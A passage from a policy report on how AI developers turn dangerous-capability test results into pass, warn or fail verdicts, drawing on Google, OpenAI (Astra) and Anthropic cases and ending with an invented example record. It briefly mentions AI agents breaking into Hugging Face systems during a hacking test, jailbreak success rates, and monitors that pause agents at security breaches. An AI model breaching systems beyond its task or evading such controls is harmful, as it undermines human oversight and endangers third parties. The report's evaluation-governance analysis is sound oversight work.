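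A poor result on one necessary step rules out the whole route, but each additional step gives the developer another chance to rule it out by mistake. If there are four 60-item tests and a score of 20 or lower counts as a pass, a model at the danger level on all four would pass at least one 2.7% of the time. Keeping this below 1% requires lowering the pass mark to 18.

The method also depends on knowing how attackers work. A gang with an accomplice inside the bank may find step 3 easy but get stuck on step 4, or it may skip step 3 altogether. Developers should therefore score the bottleneck separately for each kind of attacker and each known route.

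### Expert judgement over all the evidence

Developers can instead ask a panel of experts to weigh all the evidence together. The experts can notice that two tests share a flaw, or that a model solved an item by a method no real attacker could use. But nobody knows how often such panels are wrong, and outsiders may not be able to follow their reasoning.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates both problems. METR had extensive access to confidential evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check the conclusions.

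A panel's judgement is easier to check if each expert writes down a probability of danger before the discussion. With the losses assumed earlier, a probability below 1% supports a pass and one above 80% supports a fail. If five experts write 0.5%, 2%, 3%, 10% and 30%, the verdict is a warn, and the range shows how far they disagree.

It seems best to combine the methods. The test results set the least strict verdict allowed. An alarm on any one of the alternative routes is enough to raise that minimum, and the bottleneck within each route determines that route's result. Experts can make the verdict stricter, but they need new test results to make it more lenient.

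### Google's tracked and critical levels

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) adds a tier of tracked capability levels below the critical ones, for significant risks that can appear earlier. One level covers weapons that could cause "significant but not severe harm". Another covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google can't rule out that they would seriously undermine human control.

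When a model reaches the alert threshold for a critical level, Google assesses how close the model is to that level and draws up a response plan. Most plans will centre on safeguards. But if the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. That is reasonable when the threshold was set too low, but it also allows Google to respond to an alert by changing the threshold that triggered it.

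For a model at a tracked or critical level, Google estimates the risk that remains after safeguards. At a critical level, it also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. An internal governance body must approve the remaining risk before Google releases the model externally.

Google automatically treats a model's risk as acceptable if the model has reached neither kind of level. If the model has reached either, Google has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and it acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". The framework has no separate verdict for inconclusive evidence and no deadline for the response plan.

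### OpenAI's handling of Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework grades dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Critical models need stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

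OpenAI's earlier models had reached only High. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of testing its upcoming model Astra, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent and planned tests with government agencies and safety organisations. In this report's terms, Astra's result was a warn, and OpenAI responded much as it would to a fail.

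OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned run. The test results were only part of the reason. In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a hacking test. Astra was not involved, but the incident makes it hard to tell how much OpenAI would have slowed down because of Astra's scores alone.

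On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the model's training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, on which Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

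The warn status had lasted 25 days. OpenAI had resumed the large training run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. It now judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release, and planned to limit the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at first.

OpenAI acted before it had proof, as a warn result is meant to prompt a developer to do, and it used fresh items when it suspected a leak. It also judged the capability, the safeguards and the release itself. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. Astra has other layers of protection, so this is not its overall failure rate, but it shows why a developer should also set a pass mark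 for safeguards before testing them.

### Anthropic's zone of ambiguity

In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) called this kind of situation a "zone of ambiguity" when it explained a rewrite of its policy in February 2026. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials were also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended.

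Anthropic could respond to the ambiguity internally by adding the safeguards anyway. But it had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act too, and "we can't rule it out" turned out to be a weak argument for that. A warn result can justify precautions by one developer without convincing others to take them.

This was one of Anthropic's reasons for changing its commitments. In the May 2025 version of the policy, as Anthropic summarised it, the company promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead or all its leading competitors have strong safeguards. On 2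 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as the current policy.

A fail on the higher of Anthropic's two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons would commit the company to less than it believes safety requires. This threshold covers novel weapons, and Anthropic revised it in May 2026. If a model crosses it, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses and to advise policymakers on the most likely threats. But it recommends that the industry do more, by showing that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to get past the safeguards or steal the model.

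### Do end-state thresholds favour "not crossed"?

Anthropic's higher threshold is crossed when a team could complete the whole process with the model's help. Some critics argue that such thresholds bias verdicts towards "not crossed", because evaluators need evidence about every stage to show that a model has crossed one, so a single missing or uncertain stage is enough to deny it. Nobody can ethically test the whole process, so some stage will always be uncertain.

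An end-state threshold works like a rule that fails a model only if every test raises an alarm. If an attack has five stages and each test detects the ability needed for its stage 90% of the time, evaluators will confirm all five abilities in only 59% of the models that have them, though almost no harmless model will fail. This is the wrong balance if a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm.

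In 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but it added protections against them anyway. The precaution was sensible, but outsiders could not have predicted it from the verdict because the stated threshold did not trigger it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes another possible case. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold for AI research. One way to cross that threshold is for progress to double, or for the company to expect it to, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic decided in November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall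 rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The case shows that a verdict can come late, but it does not show that the form of the threshold caused the delay.

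Astra is a counterexample, because OpenAI declared the Critical threshold crossed when it had room to argue otherwise. The first condition for Critical requires success against "many" well-protected systems, and OpenAI could have argued that the two in its main published examples, a browser and an operating system, were not many.

The bias is real but avoidable, because it arises mainly when evaluators treat an untested stage as one the model can't do. "Not crossed" is a sound verdict if the model fails a necessary stage after a serious attempt at elicitation, but the verdict should be a warn if nobody has tested that stage.

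### Intermediate warning levels

The critics propose keeping the end-state thresholds and adding warning levels below them, based on things a developer can measure. These might include how much faster people complete a difficult step with the model, or how much human correction the model's work needs. The developer would commit in advance to a response at each level. Evidence of partial progress would then lead to stronger precautions, and the developer would have to justify any decision not to take them.

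In the bank example, one level might apply if the model halves the time the group needs for step 3. Another might apply if experts have to correct fewer than one in ten of the model's instructions for that step. Both results concern the bottleneck, though neither would show that the group could complete the attack. Google's tracked level for weapons differs because it marks a less severe harm instead of partial progress towards a severe one. Shanghai AI Lab's yellow lines are closer to the proposal.

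More levels also mean more false alarms. Three independent triggers with a 5% false-alarm rate each would flag about 14% of harmless models. That is acceptable if a trigger leads only to a warn result. A bigger problem is that the suggested measurements often come from slow trials with human participants. It would be better to base the triggers on quick tests and use the trials to check, every year or so, whether the triggers are set at the right level.

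Intermediate levels are worth adopting on these terms. Someone still has to judge that halving the time matters and a 20% saving does not, but the developer makes that judgement before it knows the result.

### Automatic responses and discretion

An automatic response prevents the developer from arguing for an exception when a release is due, and lets outsiders check whether it did what it promised. But a fixed rule can be wrong. In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because they could miss new risks or be too strict, and partly because its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. It now requires a reasoned case, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. If the case depends heavily on the risks that competitors already create, the board and a trust that appoints some of the directors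 must also approve it.

Discretion can lead to more caution than the rules require. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its policy lets it pause whenever it sees fit, but it can also end a voluntary pause when it chooses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on its developers holding it back at signs of trouble, whether by choice or because they have to.

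A committee's judgement has to be very accurate before it should be able to cancel a fail. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 models, 100 at the danger level and 900 at the warning level. With a cut-off of 25 out of 60, 92 of the danger-level models fail, and so do 32 of the warning-level models. Suppose also that failing a warning-level model does 5 units of harm and clearing a danger-level model does 100. A committee that correctly clears half of the 32 prevents 80 units of harm, but if it also clears just one of the 92, it does more harm than it prevents. Few committees can be accurate enough to avoid this without new test results.

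A committee that turns a pass into a warn risks much less, because an unnecessary warn has a loss of only 1. Automatic rules should therefore cover the immediate, reversible steps, and the committee should be free to add to them. The committee also has to choose the lasting safeguards, because these depend on details of the danger that nobody can write into a rule in advance.

| Verdict | Happens automatically | Left to judgement |
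|---|---|---|
| Pass | Work continues until the next scheduled test | Whether to test sooner |
| Warn | Release stops, internal use moves to monitored systems and the further test begins | Whether to add stricter limits |
| Fail | Release stops, the strictest security applies and an outside body receives the results | Which safeguards to build and how to test them |

### Why a warn needs a deadline

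A developer can leave a warn result unresolved almost indefinitely, especially if it can use the model internally in the meantime. The developer should set a deadline, specify the follow-up test and decide what happens if that test is inconclusive.

The deadline matters because models keep improving. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models 113 days after the date it covered. If log-odds rise by 0.3 a month, as in the running example, they rise by 1.1 in that time, which is more than the safety buffer of 0.9. A thorough review may be worth the wait, but it can't be the only way to resolve a warn.

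The developer should name the test in advance so that it can't keep trying different tests until the model passes one. The test also has to be informative enough to change the verdict, so another 60 items can work where rerunning the same 60 usually wouldn't.

The best default for unresolved warns is less obvious. With the fixed zones for 60 items, a model at the danger level gets a warn 7% of the time and one at the warning level gets a warn 20% of the time. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous, and we assign a loss of 100 to a missed danger and 5 to a false alarm. Passing every unresolved warn would add 0.7 per model tested to the average loss from missed dangers, while failing every one would add 0.9 to the average loss from false alarms. Passing them would therefore be slightly better on expected loss alone.

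But passing unresolved warns would raise the chance of missing a model at the danger level from 0.7% to 7.8%, far above the 1% limit. It would also reward the developer for not finishing the test, particularly if it expected a bad result. If unresolved warns become fails, the developer has a reason to finish quickly, and a harmless model can still pass once the test is complete. An unresolved warn should therefore default to a fail, much as bank supervisors put the burden of proof on the bank in the yellow zone.

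OpenAI already uses such a rule on a much shorter timescale. It expects staff to pause an AI system's activity if its monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company announced no comparable deadline for its verdict on Astra.

### A record for the running example

A one-page record lets an outsider check how the developer got from the score to the response. In the invented record below, the model solves 23 of the 60 items, which is a warn. The developer has another 60 items in reserve, so the final verdict depends on the total out of 120. In the two-stage plan described earlier, a total of 46 was still a warn. Here it counts as a fail so that the second test never ends in a warn, which raises the false-alarm rate from 4.5% to 5.1%.

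After a first score of 23, a model at the warning level has a 90% chance of passing the second stage, and a model at the danger level has a 97% chance of failing it.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Model | Release candidate 4, in a version without safety training |
| Danger | Help with one necessary step of an attack on a bank's network |
| Danger level | 50%, from a risk estimate that could put it anywhere from 30% to 90% |
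| Warning level | 30%, assuming tests every three months and a monthly rise of 0.3 in log-odds |
| Items | 60 independent items in random order, with 60 more sealed in reserve; crashed items count as solved |
| Elicitation | Tools that matched the best published score of an older model; one run per item, up to four hours each; a rerun of 20 items with ten times the computing budget gave the same score |
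| Grading | Two experts who did not know which model they were marking |
| First cut-offs | Pass at 0–20, warn at 21–24, fail at 25 or more |
| Final cut-offs after a warn | Pass at a total of 0–45 out of 120, fail at 46 or more |
| Error rates over both stages | A model at 50% passes 0.9% of the time; a model at 30% fails 5.1% of the time |
| Result | 23 of 60, or 38%, with a 95% interval of 27% to 51% |
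| Probability of danger | 5%, if the true rate is either 30% or 50% and the prior is 10% |
| Verdict | Warn |
| Immediate response | No release; internal use only on monitored systems; work on safeguards begins |
| Further test | An outside team runs the 60 reserve items within 30 days; 22 or fewer successes is a pass, 23 or more is a fail |
| Default | Fail, if the team has not finished by day 30 |
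| Responsibility | The head of safety carries out the response; only the outside team can extend the deadline, and the restrictions stay in force if it does |
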